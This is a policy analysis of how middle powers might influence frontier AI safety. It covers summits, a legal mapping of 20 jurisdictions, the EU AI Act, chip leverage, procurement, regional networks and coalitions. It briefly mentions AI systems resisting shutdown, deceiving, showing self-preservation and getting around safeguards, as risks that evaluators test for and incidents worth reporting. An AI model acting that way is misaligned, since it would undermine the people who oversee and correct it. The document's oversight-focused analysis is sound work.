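In *What AI Summits Are For*, written just before the New Delhi summit, Leicht doubts that summits can produce international rules at all, for two reasons. First, AI now affects so many parts of domestic and foreign policy that no meeting devoted to it can cover the subject, and a security conference or an American party convention may matter as much. Second, the US and China will govern the underlying technology themselves and "fight off any attempts to dictate its pace and shape from the outside".

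He therefore wants middle powers to use summits to advance their national strategies. Officials can find out what frontier developers are about to release, explain what their own economies need and make limited deals. He hopes this will lead to trade agreements, industrial policy and AI adoption plans rather than treaties. On this view, a ministry that understands AI and knows what it wants to buy would be more useful at a summit than an institute that can test models.

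Much of the evidence supports him. The New Delhi summit was stronger on investment than on commitments. The UK announced its institute's new security mission at the Munich Security Conference in the same month it refused to sign in Paris. The US sent its Treasury Secretary to the Paris Call meeting and then didn't sign. China has signed neither of the autumn texts.

The Safety Report and the Network, which came out of the first two summits, show that Leicht underrates what a small group of well-prepared governments can start at a summit. Governments now have a shared summary of the science, and their evaluators have found and corrected errors in one another's tests. No trade deal would have produced either result. But neither the Report nor the Network makes rules, and both began before the series had, in Leicht's words, passed its peak. They are not evidence that such a meeting could produce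 a binding agreement, and there is no sign in the table that one has.

Leicht also wrote before the incidents of summer 2026. Since then, the leaders of more than 20 countries have asked for mandatory testing, which would have seemed unrealistic in February. The demand came from outside the summit series, which fits his view that the series has lost its purpose. But governments have since put real political effort into international governance, which fits less well with his advice to leave it aside. The first two AI summits also took place when the subject was new and alarming, so opportunities for institutional work may come and go with public concern. A country that already has an institute can act while an opportunity lasts, whereas Germany needed two years.

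Governments can pursue national strategy and common rules together. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate on computing power and defence as well as AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The partnership suits both countries because Norway helped to assemble the largest group of governments behind a specific set of safety demands but has little capacity to test models, while the UK has the evaluators but stayed out of that group in September. If the British government tries to broker an AI agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027, it will need both testing capacity and a coalition of governments.

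## Can middle powers without frontier developers affect how frontier AI is built?

None of the summit texts legally binds a developer. A middle power that wants a foreign company to train or test its models differently needs a law that applies to the company, or something that the company or its home government wants. Most have neither a strong law nor an obvious bargaining chip. Leicht concludes that they should stop trying to influence development and instead govern the use of AI at home.

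### What twenty jurisdictions require

Schwab and colleagues give the fullest account of the laws. They cover 20 jurisdictions, which they chose for regional spread and for the languages their team could read. These are the EU as a whole, France, Germany, Switzerland and the UK in Europe; Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru in the Americas; Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in Asia and the Pacific; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; and Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in the Middle East.

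Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They included documents that defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or that set rules for risks specific to such systems. They excluded laws about AI in general, so the Council of Europe's convention is missing.

The 101 documents that met this test contained 382 provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks; evaluating models and verifying claims about them; prohibiting uses or capabilities and monitoring for breaches; and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, the researchers recorded who had to act, how strongly the duty was worded and whether the document was legally binding. They recorded wording and legal force separately because a document can use the word "must" without being legally binding.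 An AI model suggested most of the codings, a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

The team also recorded when it found no rule, but it called this a "confirmed absence" only if a researcher had completed the whole search and the outside expert had named no further document. Otherwise it marked the coverage as uncertain. Most policy trackers don't make this distinction, so a country without a rule looks the same as one nobody checked. A confirmed absence is still weaker evidence than a published rule, because a better search might find one.

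Many of the 205 absences presumably concern single documents rather than whole countries, since twenty jurisdictions and four subjects give only 80 combinations. South Africa, which withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, is the only jurisdiction with nothing on any of the four subjects.

Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together more than half. About half of the jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, including France and Germany, whose binding rules come from the EU.

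Binding rules are even rarer for testing, making up only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification. Four of the six require an evaluation, and only two of those four apply to companies that build models, one in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's Framework Act. The researchers write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, which conflicts with their own entry for South Korea. This may be because the Korean duty falls on "AI business operators", a broad class that also includes companies using other people's models.

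When governments mention testing, they mostly leave it to the company or agency responsible for the system. Ninety of the 136 provisions provide for self-assessment and 30 for an independent third party, with some overlap. Few define a passing result. Prohibitions also tend to take effect late, because 90 of the 127 forbid a use of AI, which a regulator can punish only after someone has attempted it. Only 24 forbid a capability, which an evaluator can look for before release.

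Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. In Bach and Newman's terms, the other ten bodies may have expertise but lack sanctioning authority. The UK has one of the world's most capable institutes, but only twelve of its 44 provisions in the study are binding. Those twelve are in two laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on providers of general-purpose models. Brazil has more binding provisions than the UK, but they concern courts, elections and criminal law. A country can therefore have technical capacity or many binding provisions and still have little power over developers.

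### Four approaches to evaluation

Schwab and colleagues sort the evaluation regimes into four families, which differ less in the tests themselves than in what happens afterwards:

| Approach | Example | Who evaluates | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duty on the developer | EU | The developer, with the AI Office able to run its own tests | The AI Office can demand changes, restrict sales or impose a fine |
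| The state as evaluator | UK | The AI Security Institute, on models that companies choose to submit | The institute can advise and publish, but cannot compel a change |
| Published methods | Singapore | Anyone who wants to use the government's tools | Nothing, unless the user decides to act |
| Borrowed authority | Australia | Mostly public agencies, on systems they use or want to use | The agency can refuse the system |

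The EU requires adversarial testing, or red-teaming, of the most capable models. Even there, the detailed rules do not insist on an outside tester.

Canada's approach has been similar to the UK's. A Canadian expert told the researchers that the country's voluntary code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

Singapore's guides list specific attacks for testers to try, which few government toolkits do, but companies are not required to use the guides. The only firm commitment is that the government itself will test frontier models.

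Australia's national AI guidance is advisory, and most of the country's stronger rules apply to the government's own use of AI. Of Australia's 25 evaluation provisions, 13 come from New South Wales. State agencies there must use an assessment framework that includes checking whether a system can be shut down without resisting and whether it shows deception or self-preservation. The state government can ask these frontier safety questions because it is the customer. A supplier that fails loses a contract with New South Wales, but that loss is unlikely to make a large developer retrain its model.

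Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would put them in the first family, but none has passed. Two Chilean experts did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form, partly because the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

### What a count of laws leaves out

The study describes texts, so it cannot show whether any developer changed a model because of one or whether regulators enforce the rules. Relying on texts probably makes some countries look weaker than they are. Japan has no binding provisions, but a Japanese expert said that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The UAE's central bank issues guidance that is not formally law, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence.

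Other choices could favour the EU. The researchers took their four subjects and many of their definitions largely from the AI Act, the OECD and the G7, so the EU could be expected to cover them best, as it does. They excluded defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules. They also created one record for each section of a document, so a long guide can yield more provisions than a shorter law that has greater force.

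The sample was not random, and the researchers warn against generalising from it. They had no strong reader of Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean, so they relied on machine translation with checks. This matters for South Korea, whose law is one of the most important in the study. The main finding would probably survive these problems. Only six of the 136 provisions are binding, so correcting a few mistakes would not show that testing is a legal duty across most of the sample.

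### Leicht's case for giving up

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that the case for treating middle powers mainly as a way to put pressure on the US and China was always doubtful and is now untenable. In his account, advocates who want middle powers to make frontier AI safer take this approach because they believe that the gravest risks arise during development and that development happens in those two countries.

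He first claims that middle powers cannot bind American developers. The EU's AI Act is the most serious attempt, and he describes it as unpopular, often delayed and based on assumptions from 2023. He thinks its code of practice is well drafted, but he expects that if a rule became a real burden, the developer would enlist the US government and the EU would back down. He thinks international agreements have even less chance, because the UN has no power over a major country that refuses to cooperate.

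He also thinks such attempts get harder each time. Europe's data-protection law spread while few politicians were paying attention, and companies had built their systems around it before serious opposition formed. AI has had no such period. Governments now treat it as a strategic asset, and the US watches for foreign rules that affect its companies.

Leicht also claims that trying to affect how frontier AI is built does harm. In the US, opponents can dismiss a safety rule as "European-style", which makes it harder to pass. In the middle powers, advocates ask governments to use limited bargaining power on a global cause while their economies face more immediate threats. Officials then stop listening to these advocates on subjects where their advice would help.

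So Leicht wants middle powers to govern deployment, meaning how people and organisations use AI once it exists. He thinks they should prepare for AI-assisted crime and attacks, invest in defensive technology, and plan for a future in which income moves from their workers to American companies. A country that does this well might eventually be strong enough to affect development too. In an interview with the podcaster Tom Reed, Leicht has also argued that allied democracies should build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That would give them influence because they would no longer be middle powers in the sense used here.

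The mapping supports much of the first claim. Almost no middle power has imposed a binding duty on developers, and the countries that drafted the strictest bills have not passed them. Most existing rules already concern the use of AI, so Schwab and colleagues conclude that these governments have in practice made the change Leicht recommends. In September 2026, all G20 members, including many middle powers, backed a US-led preference for existing regulators over new ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Most of them had already taken this approach, as nearly four in five of the 144 public bodies in the mapping existed before they took on AI.

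The claim about credibility is weaker. It rests on Leicht's reading of the political mood in early 2026, which has since changed. In June, Chatham House reported, President Trump signed an order asking developers to let US agencies test their models for 30 days before release. The testing is voluntary, but American politicians can no longer easily describe such testing as a European idea. In September, more than twenty governments called for mandatory testing, so their leaders evidently did not expect the demand to harm them much politically at home. France, India, Japan and the UK did not join them, which suggests that the demand still carries some political risk.

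The line between deployment and development is less clear than Leicht's advice implies. He accepts that companies cannot realistically build a wholly separate AI product for each market. A condition on selling a model in Europe can therefore change how a company develops it everywhere. His disagreement with supporters of the EU's approach is about whether Europe will enforce its rules under American pressure.

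### Binding law in Europe and South Korea

The EU is the best example of a middle power that can legislate for foreign developers. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Unless the provider rebuts this, it must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, wherever it has its headquarters.

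The rules for these models took effect in August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, although models released before the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The AI Office can now request information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to the OECD.

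Leicht doubts that this adds much to California's Senate Bill 53, which already makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. He has a point about transparency, but the power to test a model and take it off the market goes well beyond disclosure, at least on paper. The harder part of his objection is whether a regulator would use these powers, and they are only four months old, so that remains unclear. A regulator may hesitate to withdraw a model that European hospitals and banks use every day, even without pressure from Washington.

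The AI Office also needs people who can judge what developers tell it. M. V. Iradukunda, a researcher whom Schwab and colleagues cite, considers the Office under-resourced and warns that companies may end up leading the implementation of the code. The Office has contracted METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, to support its work on the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Outside contracts can fill a gap quickly, but the Office still needs its own staff to decide which findings justify intervention.

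South Korea shows that a single country can pass such a law. Its Framework Act of 2025 and implementing decree impose duties to assess and manage risks. In the mapping, only South Korea and the EU have a duty that depends on a property of the model. The Korean threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test to fall in the top class. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's strictest rules but fall outside South Korea's top class.

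Schwab and colleagues count South Korea as a middle power, which implies that no Korean company had crossed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP by July 2026. At that point, only a foreign model could have met it. South Korea had therefore written its most demanding category for companies that it does not host, an approach Leicht considers futile.

South Korea's AI law has large gaps, though. It does not name catastrophic risks such as AI help with biological weapons, and it creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. Financial companies can report incidents to their own supervisor, but only under voluntary guidelines. In the summer of 2026, the government was consulting on further rules for high-performance AI. South Korea's institute has participated fully in the Network's joint tests, but it has no enforcement powers. The government would therefore have to connect its evaluators to its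 regulators to do what the AI Office can.

A country with a smaller market also has less leverage over developers. A developer could postpone a launch in South Korea at little cost, but by leaving the EU it would give up one of the world's largest groups of customers. The market-size theory predicts this difference, which makes the EU a poor guide to what Kenya or Chile could achieve with the same law.

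### Does the European code apply everywhere in practice?

The EU's code of practice explains how a company can meet the AI Act's duties. According to interface, a European think tank, providers have to document all general-purpose models except most open-source ones, while the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies can refuse to sign the code, but Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that they remain bound by the Act and have to show compliance in some other way.

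Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than some summaries suggest. The OECD's policy database lists signatories as having the same "presumption of conformity" as companies that follow official European standards. Schwab and colleagues quote the AI Act to show that only such standards can give this presumption, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. Their reading is better supported. The EU has since removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid, so the most detailed safety rules in the mapping commit only the companies that signed.

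Iradukunda argues that the code can still set a global baseline because its safety measures apply to the model, not to each product built with it. Developing a different model for every market would be expensive, so a company that strengthens a model's safeguards for Europe will probably sell the same model in Nairobi and São Paulo. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also said in 2025 that the safety chapter might influence what people expect of frontier developers worldwide.

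J. Christoph, whom Schwab and colleagues also cite, disagrees about AI in general. Data-protection law made companies rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data, and after that, running a weaker system elsewhere saved them nothing. But much of AI compliance is paperwork, so a company can give European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else the legal minimum without changing the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing a risk may require changing the model, but only if the EU specifies its requirements early enough.

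The two arguments are more compatible than they first appear. If a developer tests a model for help with biological weapons and then trains it to refuse such requests, users everywhere get the safer model, but the developer's report to the EU's AI Office is not shared with regulators outside the EU. Brazil, for example, would benefit from the safer model, but its regulator would not learn what the tests found or have any say in how to run them. Switzerland seems to accept this arrangement, as expert reviewers attributed its lack of AI rules to its reliance on the EU's.

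Even for frontier models, some safeguards may not spread beyond Europe. A company could add filters or monitoring only for European users, or release a model in Europe several months late. Developers also do much of this testing for their own reasons or because of California's law, so a test that matches the code may not be due to the EU. Better evidence of EU influence would be a safeguard that a developer added after the code appeared, applied in every market and attributed to the EU's requirements. Schwab and colleagues did not look for such cases.

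The baseline argument therefore shows how the EU could influence frontier AI development, but it applies much less to other middle powers, which would be relying on rules they did not write.

### Chips and Pax Silica

A country without a safety institute can still make something essential to AI developers. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the machines that print chips, specialised optics, silicon wafers and high-bandwidth memory, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Without these, American companies could not get enough advanced processors to train their models. In theory, the suppliers could demand safety tests as a condition of supply.

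Middle powers that supply the AI industry also depend on the US. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. American export rules also cover some chip-making equipment that other countries produce with American technology. A supplier that cut off the US would lose its largest customers and could expect retaliation against its own AI industry. Leicht, who is sceptical of middle-power cooperation, calls using such leverage "economically suicidal", and Brookings, which advocates cooperation, also advises against using these supplies to apply pressure.

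Taiwan shows that a strong industrial position does not guarantee a place in international forums. It has the most valuable chip industry of the twenty jurisdictions but the lowest score for participation in international AI governance, zero, because its political status keeps it out of most of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues counted.

The US has organised many of the suppliers into its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing power and models. It had 24 signatories by September 2026. Japan and South Korea joined early, and the EU followed in late June after France initially opposed it. Members benefit because they can help one another if China restricts a critical mineral. But none of the aims Brookings lists is about how developers test their models, and the US convened the group to help it compete with China.

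Membership in Pax Silica could limit what middle powers do elsewhere. A draft US State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026 and discussed by Brookings, described signing Pax Silica as a commitment that ruled out "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica, but the wording is broad enough to cover a project by Japan, South Korea and Europe. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, so it is evidence of what some American officials wanted, not of a rule.

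Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed a more ambitious use of economic leverage. Middle powers would preserve as much of it as they could while AI advanced, then use it to secure a promise that a future superintelligent system would refuse to help the US or China disempower them. This would directly influence how developers build AI. But leverage alone would not be enough, because middle powers would also need skilled evaluators with deep access to the model to check that it really did refuse, even when its owner wanted the opposite.

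### Governments as customers

Procurement is a safer way to influence developers because a buyer can set conditions without threatening anyone. Under Japan's 2026 guideline for government use of generative AI, officials check a system before release and again after a major model update. The conditions apply only to companies that sell to the Japanese government, but those companies may find it easiest to prepare the same evidence for other customers.

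Brookings argues that middle powers can gain influence by acting together, largely through government purchasing. It accepts that none of them can match the US or China in every part of AI, and recommends that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others pool their strengths in areas where control matters more than price, such as power grids, hospitals and railways. Governments would promise to buy a fixed share of certain systems from one another's companies. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, while the EU and its members have offered up to €10 billion for new large AI computing centres.

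That comparison makes the proposal look stronger than it is, since most of the €2 trillion pays for things like roads and medicines. Even so, governments buy enough software to matter to developers. A bigger weakness is that the Brookings plan addresses dependence rather than safety. It concentrates on robots and industrial AI because the leading American companies are less dominant there, so much of the purchasing would bypass frontier models. The coalition would also need several hundred billion dollars, by Brookings' estimate, while the most likely European and national funds can provide tens of billions.

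The argument about dependence is much stronger. In June 2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A country that followed Leicht's advice to concentrate on using AI well would still have lost access. Alternative suppliers would make such a decision less damaging and put a government in a better position to demand more on safety.

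Procurement also requires some expertise, though not necessarily an institute. An official has to be able to judge whether a 200-page test report answers the purchaser's question. The EU may have an advantage because the AI Office could tell purchasers what counts as good evidence. In June 2026 the EU proposed a law that would add criteria other than price to public purchases of cloud and AI services, but Brookings doubts that the current draft would change many decisions.

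### The limits set by Washington and Beijing

The most ambitious plans depend on the US and China, which host the frontier developers. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the UK can use its G20 presidency to lead on safer AI, but that it needs both countries on board. A global agreement plainly does need both. If a treaty left out either one, developers there could carry on as before, and developers in the other would have a strong argument for their country to leave the treaty.

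Some forms of influence depend less on American consent. The EU did not need it to pass the AI Act, and an American developer has to follow the Act to sell in Europe. Consent becomes important when the EU enforces the law against a company whose government objects. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book on Google DeepMind and wants regulation soon, says he expects Europe to have to follow the American lead.

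The US and China have taken some steps on their own. Besides the American order on testing, the two countries agreed in May 2026 to reopen official talks on AI safety that had stopped in 2024. Both steps followed the limited release of models with advanced hacking abilities, including Claude Mythos. Chatham House (2026) had argued in March that rapid progress might come only after a crisis, as the Chernobyl disaster led to agreement on nuclear safety and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks. Middle powers can have a workable proposal ready for such a crisis, even though they cannot choose when it happens.

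The UK is not yet in a good position to ask the US and China, through the G20, to accept duties for frontier developers that it has not imposed itself. It can offer the G20 an institute with years of experience in testing frontier models, but no British law obliges a developer to submit a model or fix what the institute finds. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover.

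## How can countries without a large institute gain a say?

Few middle powers have a market like the EU's or an institute like Britain's, and most could not build either within a few years. They can still borrow expertise from a partner, pool staff with their neighbours, specialise in one task or join a coalition. Each option should cost less than a full institute, although governments seldom publish their costs.

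### Borrowing from a partner

The UK and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. It began in May 2024 as an agreement on the science of AI safety. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), it combines Canada's research strengths with Britain's testing expertise. The two governments plan to develop compatible security standards, share more information, and hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them.

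A smaller institute would probably gain most from staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, but the governments have promised only to explore these and have announced no budget or timetable. Visiting staff could learn things that written guidance leaves out, such as how evaluators secure their computers or what they ask a developer for. But exchanges would strain small institutes more than large ones, because a team of ten that lends out one evaluator for a year loses a tenth of its staff.

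Some sensitive information will pass through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Its members already have secure channels, so a British official can tell a Canadian colleague about a dangerous capability that neither could describe in public. Chile or Kenya could sign an agreement worded the same as one between members and still not receive that information. New Zealand, which doesn't belong to the Network, may learn things that most Network members do not.

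Governments also tend to choose partners that have something to offer. In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the UK would work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Many other countries had shown interest after the British institute tested Claude Mythos. France and Canada already had institutes, and Germany decided to create one six weeks later. Norway, which made its own agreement with Britain in November, offered diplomatic standing rather than an institute.

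Singapore and South Korea have shown that two countries can produce usable work together. Their institutes jointly tested AI agents and published the findings, but both already had a working team.

### Pooling within a region

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is trying to pool its members' work on AI safety. Its leaders adopted a declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 that set up the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN, 2025). Participation is voluntary, according to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists functions that include sharing knowledge, coordinating research and supporting national and regional safeguards. The leaders left their ministers to decide how the network would operate and who would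 pay for it.

In December 2025, the plan was for a secretariat to run the ASEAN AI Safety Network and a council of senior officials to give it strategic direction, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025). A month later, The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported that digital ministers had endorsed the declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur.

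A permanent office could save each member from finding its own expert on every subject. It would also give outsiders a single point of contact. Malaysia expects partnerships with companies, universities, international organisations and friendly governments, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*. An ASEAN–Japan text published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications already lists the network as one channel for cooperation on AI safety. These political steps are useful but don't yet amount to influence over a test or standard.

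As the only ASEAN country in the international Network, Singapore could bring tests and software to its neighbours, and bring their languages and problems to the other institutes. However, it seems to have other priorities as the next ASEAN chair. Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, reported in June that Singapore would promote shared AI tools and make it easier for companies to use data across borders.

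Malaysia wants ASEAN to work more closely with China on AI safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). A regional body can deal with several powers at once, but its members may disagree about which to work with most closely.

The EU's AI Office evaluates models on behalf of countries such as Finland and Ireland, which have no national institute in the Network, and can act on what it finds. ASEAN's members would have to give their secretariat money and legal powers for it to do the same.

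The African Union's 55 members share an AI strategy informed by dozens of experts from across the continent. Okolo and Raji describe it as non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding regional agreement. About 13 African countries had their own strategies or draft policies by July 2025, so a continental text could be especially useful to the rest. But a strategy doesn't provide the capacity to test models. If African governments wanted a shared testing team, Kenya could connect it to the Network, perhaps with neighbouring countries as associates under the tiered membership that researchers have proposed. Latin American governments lack such a connection because none of them belongs to the Network.

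### The Cambridge case for regional bodies

In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) argue that regional bodies achieve more than they get credit for. They studied 327 official documents from 2015 to 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from ASEAN, 72 from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) and 71 from the G20. A language model did the first round of coding, and the researchers then checked the quotations and developed the themes. All four bodies prioritised the same ten themes, including education, work, gender equality and climate policy.

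The researchers argue that different rules can do the same job, which they call "functional equivalence". To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, APEC encourages supervised trials of new rules and products, while the African Union wants datasets that represent African cultures. If both methods work, countries can cooperate without adopting identical laws.

The other part concerns convening power, the influence that comes from bringing others together. ASEAN engages with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at the same time so that none dominates. The G20 gets rivals to agree on minimum standards. Turobov and colleagues also think these bodies get members to comply through training and peer support rather than penalties.

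Counting safety institutes misses some of the ways countries can gain a say. ASEAN has 117 million informal workers, and rules written for registered companies may not reach them. A regional body can correct that without testing frontier models. Singapore has also brought together researchers from the US, China and elsewhere to agree on safety research priorities, known as the Singapore Consensus.

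But official documents and press releases mostly show what governments agreed to discuss. ASEAN's voluntary standards and the EU's legal duties may both aim to reduce bias, but knowing whether they work equally well would require measuring the results. The ten shared themes also leave out the safety of frontier models.

The researchers also overstate the economic weight behind this "third path". They credit the "global majority" with 62% of world GDP, but that is the share of APEC, which includes the US and China. Their evidence is therefore more useful for judging how regions adapt rules on the use of AI than how much they influence the testing of frontier models.

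### Specialising in one task

A country with few evaluators can focus on work that others can't easily do, as Kenya did with Kiswahili and its fraud tasks in the Network's joint tests. Testing in local languages needs native speakers more than computing power, and a team can start with public models. Free-riding is also difficult, because a country that doesn't help test its own language may get no results for it.

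A small office could also collect reports of incidents in which AI systems caused harm or got around their safeguards, remove confidential details and sort the cases into categories that other governments use. Both the September appeal and the Paris Call favour sharing such information. The office wouldn't need access to unreleased models, but it would need companies to report incidents. If companies had no legal duty to report, the office might receive mostly cases that journalists had already found.

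The Astralis Foundation, which funds work on AI safety, suggests that middle powers could verify agreements as neutral parties. A country that both the US and China trusted might have an advantage in this role, but it would still need inspectors who understand data centres and training runs.

Countries can gain a different kind of leverage by specialising in part of the AI industry. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), Vietnam aims to raise its share of global services for assembling, packaging and testing chips from one to eight per cent in ten years. A larger share could make other countries more dependent on Vietnam, but it wouldn't prepare Vietnamese officials to negotiate over safety tests.

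Public research centres can also develop expertise that a ministry lacks. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa produces the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares countries using evidence from local researchers. Such an index can affect which shortcomings other governments notice. But it does not give South Africa a vote or a mandate, and a centre that depends on grants may have to change its subject when its donors' priorities change.

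Such centres could build on emerging AI hubs. Okolo and Raji cite research that identifies Johannesburg, Lagos, São Paulo, Jakarta and Kuala Lumpur as such hubs. Keeping specialists there is difficult once foreign companies make them better offers.

### Learning to write standards

ISO has a "twinning" scheme that pairs a standards body from a developing country with a more experienced one. The partners can take part in a committee together or share the work of running it. This lets the newcomer learn how to comment on a draft and find allies while the committee discusses a real text.

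*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that wider access to standards bodies, especially for low- and middle-income countries, would make AI standards more legitimate and better suited to different needs. But experts also need time to use that access. Almost half of the AI experts on India's 2024 list had stopped responding to their national standards body. A training scheme would probably achieve more if it also paid for part of an expert's working time for two or three years afterwards.

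The experienced partner also has to give up staff time, and may hope for the newcomer's vote in return. Good signs that the training has worked would be that the newcomer can write a sound technical objection to its partner's proposal, and that it keeps participating after the funding ends.

### Who wants a coalition?

In mid-June 2026, policy advisers and advocates met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the Safety Report. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported that speakers wanted middle powers, possibly led by Canada, to create a new authority over AI companies, separate from the US and China. The meeting mostly followed the Chatham House Rule, which bars attendees from revealing who said what, but Yoshua Bengio said on the record that Canada and its allies could help shape a safer path for AI.

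One policy adviser doubted that Canada had enough leverage, saying that if the prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition. Carney had urged middle powers to work together in a speech at Davos earlier in the year, but the adviser thought little had come of it.

An advocate who had recently visited California said that people at frontier developers also wanted middle powers to act, because they doubted the American government's good faith. This is a second-hand account from unnamed sources, so it's weak evidence of what employees at those companies think. Sympathetic employees also couldn't give a foreign authority legal power over their employers.

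The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a different coalition, led by the US, at the G7 summit in France that same week. Carney reportedly agreed that the US could lead it. An American-led group would be closer to the AI companies and their models, but it would leave middle powers dependent on the government that some people in Ottawa distrusted.

The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good* raises another objection to Canadian leadership: Canada still lacks a functioning AI law. Canada has done more diplomatically since June. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened like-minded ministers on 18 September, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). Carney then signed the Nordic appeal, and Canada joined the Paris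 Call.

British think tanks would like the UK to lead. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published in October, argues that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that the UK should help. In August, Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) had recommended "coalitions of the willing" on different subjects. Such coalitions would require less of each member than one large alliance, since a country could join the work on testing without joining the work on chips.

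Other proposals are more specific about what members should contribute. Turobov (2025) wants the UK and other middle powers to develop compatible AI standards together, which would mainly require experts and time. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the defence think tank RUSI, recommends shared public procurement, standards and verification. Shared procurement is a bigger commitment because governments would have to accept some joint choices about what their agencies buy.

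The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for project proposals, offers funding that does not require any government to take part. The foundation and its partner, Macroscopic Ventures, expect to give about $10 million to researchers, writers, builders and conveners. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million, so the money could fund anywhere from five to a hundred projects. Applications closed on 23 October, and decisions can take eight weeks.

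The call covers building leverage, using it to make AI safer, and helping the US and China coordinate. Its advisers include Bengio and Leicht, although Leicht doubts that middle powers can influence how frontier AI is built. The ten countries it gives as examples are all rich, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The foundation says it has no fixed list, but countries with the fewest evaluators may find it hardest to produce a competitive application.

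### Who pays, who sees the models and who leads?

A coalition that publishes its test results will have trouble with free-riding. If five countries pay for a shared repository, a sixth can read it for free, so every government has a reason to let others pay. Restricting access to members would exclude the poorest countries along with the free-riders. Accepting different kinds of contributions may work better. For example, one country could provide computing power and another could provide translators or incident reports.

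Secrecy is harder to deal with, because developers are wary of sharing unreleased models with many governments. A coalition could reduce the problem by sending its tests to an institute that already has access to the model. Kenya could write a set of questions in Kiswahili, for example, and the British institute could run them on an unreleased model and return only the scores. Kenya would still have to trust the British team to run the test properly, and the developer would have to let the team share the results.

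Relying on a lead country also has risks, as the American institute's change of mission in 2025 showed. But refusing to follow anyone may not make a country independent. Brookings observes that middle powers that haven't built their own framework still default to ones that Washington organises.

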